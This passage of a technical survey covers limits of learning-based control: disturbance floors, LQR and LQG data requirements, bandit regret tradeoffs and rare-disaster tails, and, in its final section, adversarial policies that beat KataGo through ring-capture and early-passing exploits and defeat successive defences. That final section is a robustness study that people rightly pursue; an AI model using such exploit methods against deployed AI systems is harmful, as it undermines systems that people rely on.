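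The floor on the plant input is lower when the disturbance is predictable. If each value of the disturbance is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise, and the overall standard deviation is still 1, then the fresh noise has a standard deviation of only 0.44 and the floor drops from 2 to 0.87. For a constant disturbance or a pure sine wave, the past completely determines the present, so the floor is zero and a controller that learns the pattern can cancel the disturbance.

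The same method gives a lower bound on the largest size of the plant input, but this bound is not always attainable. If the disturbance is spread uniformly between −1 and 1, Fang and Zhu's formula gives 2 for the plant in the example, whereas the true minimum is 3. Let m be the largest size that the state reaches, which is at least 1. When the state is near m, the controller must choose z no higher than about −(m + 1), in case the disturbance is near 1. If the disturbance turns out to be near −1, the plant input is about −(m + 2) or lower, which is at most about −3. Fang and Zhu leave the question of which bounds are attainable in general to future work.

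They prove the floor without the factor M for plants that are nonlinear or change over time, provided the plant takes at least one step to respond.

### When the plant moves faster than the learner

Fang and Zhu's floor is the same whether or not the designer knows the plant. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How Much Uncertainty Can Be Dealt with by Feedback?*, found a limit that comes entirely from not knowing it. For the plant y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1), every feedback law fails for some f once L reaches 3/2 + √2, as Guo's survey describes. Here L bounds how much f can differ between two distant points, roughly |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L|x − x′| plus a constant.

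A short calculation explains the number. It ignores the noise and the constant, which matter little when y is large. Suppose the past values of y span a range of width R, and the latest value extended that range by a distance d. The controller has no data on f at the latest value, so it uses f at the nearest earlier one, and its estimate can be wrong by up to L·d. It can aim the next value of y at any target, and the safest is the middle of the range. The next value then lands at most L·d from the middle, and so at most L·d − R/2 beyond the edge. If L·d − R/2 is positive, it becomes the new d, and the range grows by that amount.

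| Step | Overshoot d if L = 2 | Range R if L = 2 | Overshoot d if L = 3 | Range R if L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 4.25 | 5.75 | 9.25 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 5.63 | 12.6 | 21.9 |
| 4 | none | 5.63 | 26.9 | 48.8 |

With L = 2, after four steps the range is wide enough to contain the next error. Later values then fall between earlier ones, so the nearest past value gets closer and the estimates improve. With L = 3, the overshoot eventually roughly doubles at every step.

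Eliminating R from the two rules gives d(n+1) = (L + ½)·d(n) − L·d(n−1). Its solutions grow exponentially if λ² − (L + ½)λ + L = 0 has real roots, which requires (L + ½)² ≥ 4L. Otherwise they oscillate, and d eventually turns negative, which means the overshoot stops. For L above 1, the boundary between the two cases is L = 3/2 + √2.

The same recursion shows why no other law does better. Past observations determine f only near the values already visited. At a new value y, a distance d outside the visited range, those observations allow any f(y) within L·d of the value of f at the edge. Whatever the controller does, one of the two extremes of f(y) sends the next value at least L·d − R/2 beyond the range. An opponent who knows the law can make these choices in advance and combine them into one fixed f that defeats it.

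This argument holds however the controller computes u, so it covers a neural network that retrains after every observation and one with unlimited memory and computing power. A network trained beforehand on many similar plants is still a function of its observations, so it fails for some f in the class. Training beforehand can help if the real plants come from a narrower class. For example, if f is a straight line through the origin, one or two observations determine its slope closely enough to control it, however steep it is.

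Above the threshold, data do not help because they come only from the range that y has already visited, and y keeps leaving that range. The controller learns f in the visited range, but too late to use it.

### What more data can remove

The problem is easier if engineers can run experiments before designing the controller. In the earlier example, the plant's eigenvalue is 2, but suppose the designer has only an estimate a. The best gain for a plant with eigenvalue a is a − 1/a, and using this gain as if the estimate were correct is called certainty equivalence.

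| Estimated eigenvalue | Gain | Mean square of the plant input | Excess over the floor of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.83 | grows without limit | infinite |
| 1.7 | 1.11 | 6.86 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 2.01 | 1.51 | 4.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 2.1 | 1.62 | 4.07 | 0.07 |
| 2.5 | 2.1 | 5.45 | 1.45 |

For small errors, the excess is about 8.3 times the square of the error. Estimation errors typically shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of experiments, so the excess shrinks as 1/N. More experiments do not lower the floor of 4, because even a designer who knows the plant exactly cannot get below it.

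The 1/N rate holds more generally. The linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, is the controller that minimises a weighted sum of the squared state and the squared control signal when it can measure the whole state. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to design an LQR from N experiments. Certainty equivalence treats the estimated system as if it were exact. Robust control finds the gain with the smallest worst-case loss over all systems consistent with the data. Domain randomisation, which is popular in robotics, minimises the average cost over a random sample of plausible systems. The excess cost falls as 1/N for all three. Certainty equivalence and domain randomisation reach the best possible rate up to a constant factor, while the bound for robust control is larger.

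With little data, however, caution can be worthwhile. In the example, a gain of 2 raises the cost from 4 to 5 when the eigenvalue really is 2, but it keeps the plant stable for any eigenvalue between 1 and 3. A gain of 1.5 fails to stabilise the plant if the eigenvalue is above 2.5. Fujinami and colleagues find a similar pattern. Their bounds hold only after a minimum number of experiments, which can be much smaller for robust control because it can stabilise a plant from a rough estimate. These minimums are sufficient conditions, so the number of experiments actually needed may be far lower. The evidence that robust control is less efficient with plentiful data comes from numerical experiments, not a proof. The tradeoff between caution and performance fades as data accumulate.

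### Plants that are hard to learn

The factor in front of 1/N depends on the plant and can be very large. *How are policy gradient methods affected by the limits of control?* (Ziemann, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2022) studies a common form of reinforcement learning that estimates the gradient of the cost with respect to the controller's gain, then adjusts the gain to lower the cost. The paper proves a lower bound on the error of any estimate of this gradient from N experiments of T steps each, with limited average input energy. The bound shrinks as 1/√(NT), but for an unstable plant it grows without limit as the input has less and less effect on the plant.

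In the scalar plant x(k+1) = ax(k) + bu(k) + w(k), b measures how strongly the input acts. For an unstable plant with a small b, halving b quadruples the lower bound on the learner's error, so the learner needs sixteen times as much data for the same accuracy. Halving b also quadruples the lowest control cost achievable with full knowledge of the plant.

The error in the gradient can also be large when the plant is stable. Ziemann and colleagues describe a chain of stages in which each stage passes twice its value to the next, and the input acts only on one end. Each stage would settle down on its own, but the error can grow exponentially with the number of stages. For a plant with 12 state variables, one factor in their calculation is above a million.

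They also show that no amount of data is enough if the set of possible plants is too large. If |a| > 1 and the sign of b is unknown, no fixed linear gain stabilises both plants, so wherever the gradient is finite for one, it is infinite for the other. A controller that learns while it runs can avoid this obstacle by trying an input, observing which way the state moves and then choosing the sign of its gain.

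An optimal controller can lose its robustness guarantees when it has to estimate the state. The linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller solves the same problem as LQR when the sensors are noisy and show only part of the state. It combines the LQR gain with a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from the measurements. In continuous time, LQR has guaranteed stability margins, meaning that the plant can differ from its model by a certain amount without making the loop unstable. Doyle showed in 1978 that LQG has no such guarantee and that its margins can be arbitrarily small.

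Doyle's result applies to one design method, not to every controller. Engineers responded with methods such as H∞ control, which gives up some average performance to protect against the worst case. For some plants, though, no controller is robust. An example is a plant with an unstable pole p close to a right-half-plane zero z, where the peak sensitivity |(z + p)/(z − p)| grows without limit as the two approach each other.

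Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, connect these results to the amount of data that a learner needs. They consider any algorithm that turns N experiments into a fixed linear controller. To rule out an algorithm that ignores the data and happens to guess right, they measure its worst performance over a small neighbourhood of plants. Once N is large enough, the excess cost is at least

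¼ · Tr(H · F⁻¹) / N

Here H measures how sharply the cost rises when the designer uses slightly wrong parameters, F measures how much information each experiment gives about them, and Tr adds up the result over all the parameters. Certainty equivalence achieves the same expression with ½ in place of ¼, so the bound is at most a factor of two too low when data are plentiful. The theorem does not cover controllers that keep adapting after deployment.

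One example from Lee and colleagues follows Doyle's. A single number σ sets both the noise in the sensor and the penalty on using the input. As σ falls towards zero, the cost of the best controller approaches a constant, but the excess cost of learning from N experiments grows as 1/(Nσ^(3/2)). If σ falls by a factor of 100, the learner needs 1,000 times as many experiments to keep the same excess cost. Learning gets harder because, with accurate measurements and a small input penalty, the optimal controller is very aggressive and leaves the loop close to instability, so a small error in the model has a large effect. Designers can avoid this by assuming that the sensor is noisier than it is, but the controller then performs slightly worse when data are plentiful. Lee and colleagues describe the example as contrived, but say that similar sensitivity occurs in plants that respond strongly to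 some inputs and weakly to others.

In another example, the plant has two poles at 1 and a zero at 1 + ξ. Halving a small ξ makes the best cost with a known plant about eight times higher and the excess cost of learning, the only part that data can remove, about sixteen times higher.

### Risk moved between possible plants

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Data-Driven Control*, claim a waterbed effect for learned controllers. They define a design method's risk as its expected loss compared with that of a designer who knows the plant, and sum it over all the plants under consideration. Their theorem gives a lower bound on this total for every method. They conclude that if a method's risk is below the bound's curve for some plants, it must be above the curve for others.

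A simpler problem illustrates the idea. Suppose a number θ between −1 and 1 must be estimated from a single measurement with a noise variance of 0.5. Reporting the measurement itself gives a total risk of 1.0. Always answering 0 gives 0.667, with no error if θ is 0 and large errors if θ is near −1 or 1. A Bayesian estimate, which averages all possible values of θ, weighted by how well each fits the measurement, gives 0.392. The lower bound on total risk is 0.372.

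The sum of the risks differs from one rule to another, so it is not conserved. Switching from reporting the measurement to reporting the Bayesian estimate reduces the sum by about 60%. The tradeoff becomes tight only near the lower bound, and it is a frontier rather than a conservation law like Bode's waterbed effect. The formula also implies that the bound shrinks with more data. Averaging 100 measurements instead of using one lowers it from 0.372 to about 0.009.

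The same pattern appears in their tests of controllers. In a one-step control problem, certainty equivalence had a total risk of 0.178, while a controller designed to minimise the total had 0.039. The bound was 0.038. The second controller benefited from knowing the range of possible plants, and it did worse when the plant's gain was close to zero than elsewhere in the range.

For LQR, He and colleagues tested scalar plants with 20 data points each. All the methods did poorly when the input had little effect and the plant was close to instability. A Bayesian method that gave more weight to plants near the middle of the range did better there than one that weighted all plants equally, but worse near the edges. Which plants to favour depends on which ones the designer expects to meet, as Rao and colleagues argued about learning in general. The LQR comparison uses an approximate loss that is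 accurate only near the best controller. The bound may also be unreachable, because the theorem does not guarantee that any real controller matches its optimal solution.

### Errors that data do not correct

The 1/N rate holds only if the designer's model can represent the true plant. Lee and colleagues give an example in which the designer assumes that one entry of the plant's input matrix is 1 + ε when it is really 1, and estimates the other entry from data. The estimate converges to the true value, but an excess cost of about ε²H remains however many experiments the designer runs. In their version of Doyle's example, H grows without limit as σ falls, so even a small ε can produce a large excess cost. This excess cost would disappear if the designer estimated both entries, so it is not a limit on every controller.

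The data must also distinguish between plants whose best controllers differ, and a controller that already works well may not produce such data. In the scalar plant x(k+1) = ax(k) + bu(k) + w(k), suppose every experiment uses the rule u = −1.5x. The data then determine only the combination a − 1.5b. A plant with a = 2 and b = 1 and a plant with a = 3.5 and b = 2 both give 0.5, so no number of these experiments can distinguish them, although their best gains differ. Adding a random signal to the input makes it possible to estimate a and b separately, but it also disturbs the plant during the experiments.

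## Bandit algorithms: regret moved between arms and into rare disasters

A multi-armed bandit is the simplest problem in which a learner's own choices determine which data it gets. The name refers to a row of slot machines. Each of the K arms gives a random reward with a fixed average that the learner does not know. In each of n rounds, the learner pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Online advertisers use bandit algorithms to choose which advertisement to show.

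In control terms, the arms are the plant. Pulling an arm does not change any arm's average reward, so nothing can become unstable, and a bad choice loses only the difference between the best arm's average reward and that of the arm chosen. Regret is the expected total of these losses. If the best arm has an average reward of 0.6, pulling an arm with an average of 0.5 a thousand times adds 100 to the regret.

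The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) is a common method. It adds a bonus to each arm's average reward so far and pulls the arm with the highest sum. An arm's bonus shrinks with more pulls, so the algorithm keeps returning to arms it has little data on.

Worst-case regret is the largest regret over all possible sets of averages. Wide gaps between arms are easy to detect and tiny gaps add little regret, so the worst cases lie in between. The worst-case regret of the best algorithms grows in proportion to √(nK).

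### Favouring one arm

A company that is trying out new strategies may want especially small regret if its existing strategy turns out to be the best. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, worked out what that costs. Let Bᵢ be the worst-case regret for arm i, meaning the most that the learner can lose compared with always pulling arm i. Up to constant factors, and as long as no Bᵢ is close to its maximum of n, every strategy satisfies

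Bᵢ ≥ Σ n/Bⱼ, summed over all the other arms j

If one arm has a worst-case regret of B, some other arm has a worst-case regret of order nK/B. The theorem covers every causal strategy, including randomised ones. It assumes independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 and mean rewards that differ by at most 1.

The proof uses the fact that a learner gets information about an arm only by pulling it. Suppose arm 1, the favoured arm, is better than arm k by a small amount ε. In a second situation, arm k is better than arm 1 by ε and everything else is the same. The learner can tell the two situations apart only by pulling arm k, and because of the noise it needs about 1/ε² pulls. If it makes fewer, it will usually stay with arm 1 in the second situation too, and lose about nε. To keep the regret for arm k down to Bₖ, the learner must therefore be able to detect a lead of about ε =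 Bₖ/n, which takes (n/Bₖ)² pulls. In the first situation each of those pulls adds Bₖ/n to the regret for arm 1, for a total of n/Bₖ. Every other arm adds a similar amount, which gives the sum in the theorem.

With 10 arms and 1,000,000 rounds, nK is 10 million. Ignoring constants, a learner that treats all arms alike has a worst-case regret of about 3,200 for each arm. Holding one arm to about 320 raises the regret for some other arm to about 32,000. The full inequality also limits how the learner can divide the added regret among the other nine arms. If they share it equally, each has a regret of about 28,000. If the designer ranks them, the highest-ranked of the nine can have about 8,800, but the lowest-ranked then has about 80,000.

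The constant in Lattimore's theorem is large enough to matter here. The printed factor is 8, but one step of the proof leaves out a square, and correcting it raises the factor to 16 without changing the rate. With 16, the theorem guarantees only that the worst of the nine other arms has a regret of at least about 1,800, but each further tenfold cut in the favoured arm's regret still raises this lower bound tenfold.

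Lattimore also gives an algorithm that reaches the frontier within a constant factor of 252. It works like UCB but subtracts Bᵢ/n from each arm's score. In the example, this lowers the score of each unfavoured arm by about 0.028. If an unfavoured arm is better by less than that, the learner may never switch to it, and its regret over a million rounds can reach 28,000.

Two changes to the problem remove most of the tradeoff. The first is to give the learner more feedback. In the experts problem, the learner sees the rewards of all the arms after each round, including those it did not choose. An algorithm can then give each arm a prior weight ρ and have a regret of about √(n ln(1/ρ)) relative to that arm. With the same 10 arms and million rounds, equal weights give a regret of about 1,500 for each arm. Raising one arm's weight until its regret falls to 320 increases the regret for the others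 only to about 2,100. A program that makes small trades on a busy market is close to this case, because it can work out afterwards what its other options would have earned.

The second change is to fix the gaps between the arms and let n grow. UCB's regret then grows only logarithmically in n, and Lattimore shows that a version of UCB that favours one arm has the same long-run rate for all reasonable choices of B. The tradeoff therefore applies when the gaps are too small to detect reliably in n rounds.

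### Exploiting structure that may be absent

A learner can also favour a type of problem instead of an arm. *Causal Bandits* (Liu, Attias and Roy, 2024) studies learners that see extra information, the context, after each action. Suppose a shop is testing 100 page layouts and sees which of four products each visitor clicks on. The structure is benign if the chance of a sale after a given click is the same for every layout. The shop can then pool data from all the layouts and learn four averages instead of 100.

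With A actions, Z possible contexts and n rounds, an algorithm built for benign problems has a worst-case regret of about √(Zn), while an ordinary one has about √(An). The first kind can fail badly when the structure is absent. The causal version of UCB then has a regret proportional to n on some problems. Liu and colleagues asked what an algorithm can achieve if it does not know which kind of problem it faces. Let R₁ be its worst-case regret on benign problems and R₂ its worst-case regret on all problems. Unless R₂ is itself proportional to n, every algorithm satisfies

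R₁ · R₂ ≥ c · A · n

for some constant c. For the shop with a million rounds, and ignoring constants, an algorithm that ignores the structure has a regret of 10,000 on both kinds of problem. One that reaches the best possible 2,000 on benign problems must accept 50,000 on others. A designer can also choose a point in between, such as 5,000 and 20,000.

The reason resembles Lattimore's. A learner that relies on the structure reduces its regret by not testing each layout separately, so it can miss a single layout that breaks the pattern.

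Liu and colleagues reach every point on this frontier, up to logarithmic factors, by running two algorithms side by side, one that exploits the structure and one that ignores it. A test suspends whichever earns less than its guarantee implies. An earlier method switched permanently to the one that ignores the structure as soon as it detected a problem, and its worst-case guarantee was weaker.

All these algorithms also need to know in advance how often each action leads to each context. Without that information, no algorithm beats √(An), even on benign problems. In the example, total errors of about 0.001 in each layout's click frequencies would do little harm, but errors of about 0.01 could eliminate the gain.

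*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes the same pattern in linear bandits, where the expected reward is a linear function of an action's features. It constructs two closely related sets of problems and shows that any algorithm that does well on one must do badly on the other. No single algorithm can therefore match the target rate at every level of difficulty without knowing the level in advance, which settles an open question.

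### Large regret in rare runs

Regret is an average over many runs, so it may be low even when a few runs go very badly. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that this average has a minimum on any fixed problem for every consistent algorithm. An algorithm is consistent if its pulls of worse arms grow more slowly than any power of the number of rounds, n, on every problem in a given class. Such an algorithm must pull each worse arm about ln(n)/d times, where d measures how much evidence one pull gives that the arm is not the best. For Gaussian rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and a gap of Δ in mean reward, d is Δ²/2. With a gap of 0.5 and a million rounds, this comes to about 110 pulls and a regret of 55.

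Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, call an algorithm optimized if it reaches this minimum on every problem in its class. Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, a refined version of UCB, are two well-known examples. For Gaussian and most other continuous rewards, Fan and Glynn prove that any optimized algorithm has a heavy-tailed regret distribution. For x from a small power of n up to nearly n, the chance that it pulls the second-best arm more than x times is roughly 1/x, ignoring factors that change more slowly than any power of n.

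If average regret is about ln(n), the tail cannot be much heavier than this. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a nonnegative quantity exceeds x is at most its average divided by x, and optimized algorithms come close to that bound.

These disasters usually begin with bad luck in the first few pulls of the best arm. Suppose the best arm leads by 0.5, but its early rewards make it seem to trail by D. KL-UCB largely stops pulling it after about 2 ln(n)/D² pulls. The chance that the rewards from those pulls are this misleading is about n raised to the power −((D + 0.5)/D)². If D is 0.5, the exponent is −4 and the chance is negligible. If D is 5, the exponent is −1.21, and with a million rounds a single reward 5.5 standard deviations below average is enough. As D grows further, the exponent approaches −1. A worse arm is far less likely to keep looking good by mistake, because that would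 take bad luck over a large share of all the rounds.

If each reward is either a win or a loss, early results can't be arbitrarily bad, so the tail is thinner. For arms that win 50% and 40% of the time, the chance that regret exceeds x falls as about x^−1.36. The exponent approaches −1 again as the win rates of the two best arms get closer.

A disaster in roughly one run per million may not matter to a company running a single experiment. But such a disaster becomes much more likely if the designer's assumptions about the rewards are wrong. Fan and Glynn examine KL-UCB with a Gaussian model whose assumed variance is too small. If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the probability that regret exceeds x falls as 1/√x instead of 1/x. The chance of wasting most of a million rounds is then closer to one in a thousand, and the average regret grows roughly as √n instead of ln(n).

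Any underestimate of the variance eventually makes regret grow faster than logarithmically, but a small underestimate does little damage until the run is very long. If the true variance is 10% higher than assumed, the theorem's lower bound on average regret grows only as about n^0.09, which is between 3 and 4 at a million rounds.

Correlated rewards have a similar effect. If a third of each reward's deviation from the average carries over to the next reward from the same arm, the probability that regret exceeds x falls no faster than about 1/√x, even if the algorithm uses the correct variance.

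### Paying for a thinner tail

Fan and Glynn reduce this risk by widening the bonus in KL-UCB so that it explores 1 + b times as much. The tail of the regret distribution then falls at least as fast as 1/x^(1+b). In the Gaussian example with a gap of 0.5, setting b to 1 raises the average regret from about 55 to 110 and lowers the chance of a disaster from about one in a million to about one in a trillion. This setting also keeps regret logarithmic if the true variance is up to twice the assumed one.

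They also prove that no algorithm can get the thinner tail with fewer pulls of the worse arms. An algorithm whose tail is that thin on every problem in the class must pull each worse arm at least 1 + b times as often as the Lai–Robbins minimum. This result holds for every algorithm and any class of reward distributions with finite averages, whereas the 1/x law holds only for optimized algorithms.

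Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, show that the heavy tail comes from requiring very low regret on each fixed problem. For every consistent algorithm, optimized or not, the probability of disaster falls more slowly than exp(−n^β) for every β > 0. But an algorithm can have nearly the best worst-case regret, of order √(n ln n), and a probability of disaster that falls exponentially in √n. Their algorithm achieves both by exploring more than UCB at the beginning and less near the end.

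Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu later worked out the full tradeoff between expected regret and the risk of very large regret in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023). They prove the lower bounds for two arms with Gaussian noise and give algorithms for any number of arms that match them up to logarithmic factors. The table combines their result with Fan and Glynn's for Gaussian rewards.

| Expected regret on a fixed problem | Best possible chance of wasting a fixed share of all rounds |
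|---|---|
| The Lai–Robbins minimum, of order ln(n) | About 1/n |
| 1 + b times that minimum | About 1/n^(1+b) |
| Of order n^β, with β between 0 and 1 | About e^(−cn^β), for some constant c |

In the last row, a wrong guess about the noise level changes only the constants. Knowing n in advance does not improve the chances in the table, but it makes medium-sized losses less likely.

### From bandits to reinforcement learning

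In full reinforcement learning, actions also change the situation that the learner faces next. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) studies problems with finitely many states and actions over N episodes of fixed length. Its first algorithm estimates where each action leads and adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions. The squared bonus grows with the logarithm of N in earlier algorithms of this kind, but as N^α in this one, where the designer chooses α between 0 and 1.

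A larger α raises their upper bound on expected regret, which grows as N^α. It also lowers their upper bound on the probability that the learner's estimates are badly wrong, which falls exponentially in N^α. They find a similar pattern for Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly, without modeling where the action leads.

These upper bounds show that a designer can get a thinner tail by accepting higher expected regret, but not that the increase is necessary. The bandit results imply that some increase is. A bandit with wins and losses is a special case of the problem these bounds cover, in which one action leads to a good or a bad state with unknown probabilities and the state then fixes the reward. A learner that must handle every such problem must handle these bandits too, so Fan and Glynn's bound on the expected regret required for a thinner tail applies to it. How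 the required increase depends on the number of states and the length of an episode remains open.

*Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) extends a method of proof like Lattimore's to arms with hidden states. It derives a minimum regret by comparing two problems that are hard to tell apart but have different best arms. It does not establish a tradeoff between two scores.

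*Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) measures regret against the best long-run average reward in problems where the learner can get from any state to any other. Bandits always have this property because a bad pull doesn't change the other arms, but problems in which exploration can do irreversible harm lack it.

### Arms compared with frequencies

The five questions have different answers for the two main results.

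| Question | Lattimore's frontier | Fan and Glynn's tail |
|---|---|---|
| Which controllers? | Every strategy | Optimized algorithms for the 1/x law; every algorithm for the cost of a thinner tail |
| Which environments? | Gaussian noise, averages at most 1 apart | Independent rewards; the 1/x law also needs a suitable family, such as Gaussian |
| What is bounded? | The worst-case regrets of the arms, jointly | Average regret for a given chance of disaster |
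| Can a controller attain it? | Yes, within a constant factor | Yes, in the limit of many rounds |
| Which premise could an agent drop? | Seeing only the chosen arm's reward | Keeping regret logarithmic on every problem |

A bandit designer chooses which arms have high regret, much as a control designer chooses which frequencies have poor performance. With two arms, the frontier is B₁B₂ = n, so the logarithms of the two regrets add up to ln(n), and lowering one raises the other by the same amount. This closely resembles Bode's integral for a stable plant, which has the same form. With ten arms the tradeoff is worse, because dividing one arm's regret by ten multiplies the regret of each of the other nine by about ten.

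The analogy with Bode's total fails for a badly designed learner. Choosing between two arms at random gives a worst-case regret of 500,000 for each over a million rounds, and replacing that learner with UCB greatly reduces both. Lattimore's result therefore limits how low the two regrets can be together, but it doesn't keep their total constant. The limit per round also shrinks as the learner gathers data, since the product of the two arms' average regrets per round can be as low as about 1/n after n rounds, whereas Bode's total stays the same however long the loop runs.

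The tradeoff between average regret and rare disasters is even further from zero-sum. In the Gaussian example, 55 more units of regret make a disaster about a million times less likely, which is worthwhile in most applications.

Finally, a disturbance in a feedback loop can contain many frequencies at once, and the loop amplifies all those in its weak range. But only one arm of a bandit is the best, so the large regrets allowed for the other arms may never occur. In the ten-arm example, if the company judges each plan by its worst case, limiting the regret for the existing strategy to 320 is worthwhile only if the company is about 90% sure that this strategy is the best.

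## Game-playing programs: Go and poker

A bandit's arms pay the same whatever the learner does, but an opponent in a game can study a player and choose the replies that hurt it most. Go and poker are both zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The value v of such a game is the average result when both sides play perfectly. A strategy's exploitability is the most it can lose compared with that value:

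exploitability of σ = v − min u(σ, τ), over all opposing strategies τ

Here u(σ, τ) is the average result of strategy σ against strategy τ. Both games have a strategy with zero exploitability, which no opponent can take advantage of. But in poker, a player who wants to win as much as possible from a particular weak opponent has to become exploitable by others. Go players do not face this tradeoff under the usual scoring.

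### Perfect play in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround territory. Both see the whole board. Most rule sets include a superko rule, which forbids recreating an earlier position, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues explain in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Under this rule, every game ends after a finite number of moves.

Someone with unlimited time could find perfect play in Go by working backwards from finished games, whose winners are known. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and otherwise it is lost. Repeating this rule eventually gives the winner from the empty board. White usually receives a number of points ending in a half as compensation for moving second, which rules out draws. One colour therefore has a strategy that beats every opponent.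 The other colour loses against perfect play whatever it does, so its player can set any trap that suits the opponent without worsening the guaranteed result.

Perfect information alone would not remove the tradeoff. If draws were possible, a player in a drawn position might choose a move that loses to perfect play but beats a particular weak opponent.

In a game like Go, a strategy assigns a move to every position and the history that led to it, so improving one move leaves the others unchanged and cannot lower the strategy's overall guarantee. Designers of linear feedback loops do not have this freedom, because Bode's integral constrains sensitivity across all frequencies jointly.

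Nobody knows the perfect strategy for Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). Best play is not fully settled even on a 9 by 9 board. The *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most opening lines judged to be draws are still judged to be draws, but the evaluations of some variations have changed a lot since 2024.

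### Attacks on KataGo

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and it learns by playing against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, with the amount of search measured in visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans.

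The adversary was a second program trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could only make legal moves, but during training it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After KataGo was given a hard-coded rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

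Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the repaired version. The new adversary leads KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures it. It won 97% of its games against the original program at 4,096 visits, 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million. It played only 50 games at each of the two higher settings. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

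The adversary is a weak Go player and loses to human amateurs. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the method from its game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

### Three defences and what happened to them

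From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring was forming. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training against the improved networks it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues went on to attack later networks and tested two other defences.

In one approach, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo's network partly on games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new network. In the other, they replaced the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might judge the safety of a group by a local procedure that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a vision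 transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, until it played at about the level of top humans.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after a year of training on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
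| The same network, with a different type of attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Network after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| The same network, with an adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is large because the transformer had little training and the adversary's total includes the compute used for the original attack. Adapting that attack to the transformer took less compute than training the transformer.

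All but one of the attacks in the table use rings. The exception leads KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, after which the superko rule stops it from recapturing. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions to its training data from this attack and from the ring attack that had won 65% of its games. Their win rates fell to 0% and 3%, but a newly trained ring attack beat the improved network in most games.

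*ResTNet* (2024) tested a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. The ring adversary's average success rate fell well below the 70% it had against the ordinary design, but Tseng and colleagues note that the hybrid remained vulnerable. At the end of 2025, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* still used KataGo as an example of how susceptible trained game players are to adversaries. The newest network targeted in the published attacks dates from May 2024, the month KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks.

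### Were the weaknesses moved or only uncovered?

A new attack followed every repair, but the evidence from ring attacks is against a waterbed effect, in which each repair creates the next weakness. If repairs created the weaknesses, a new attack should fail against networks from before the repair. Tseng and colleagues found that the adversary that beat the network of May 2024 also beat earlier KataGo networks of the same design, and that the final adversary of the nine-round experiment beat every earlier version of its target.

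The weakness behind the two-stone attack probably predates the repair too, though the evidence is less clear. That adversary did poorly against older networks, but KataGo's developer examined those networks and found that they misjudged the same positions.

A human amateur can also avoid all these attacks almost every time, for example by capturing the stones inside the ring first. In principle, a program could play the amateur's moves in these positions and KataGo's moves everywhere else, which would make it stronger than KataGo against the adversaries and no weaker against anyone else. The program would need a reliable way to recognise these positions, which KataGo has so far not learned from its training.

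Self-play is part of the explanation. KataGo learns from positions reached in games between two copies of itself, and neither copy gains by building rings if neither can punish them. Idealised forms of self-play converge to an unexploitable strategy, but Tseng and colleagues suspect that the real procedure gets stuck when the only opponent has the same strengths and habits.

Function approximation also contributes. The network cannot store a separate move for every position, so it generalises from examples, and each new variant of the ring seems to fall outside what it learned from the previous ones. Since all positions share the same weights, a correction for one can also damage play in another. After the nine rounds, the hardened network lost 66% of its games to the original at equal search. The size of this observed tradeoff between robustness and ordinary strength depends on the training.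 In the nine-round experiment, 18% of the games were against an adversary, and the researchers had switched off several features of KataGo's normal training. KataGo's developers used a few tenths of a percent, and their networks grew stronger while becoming nearly immune to the old attacks.

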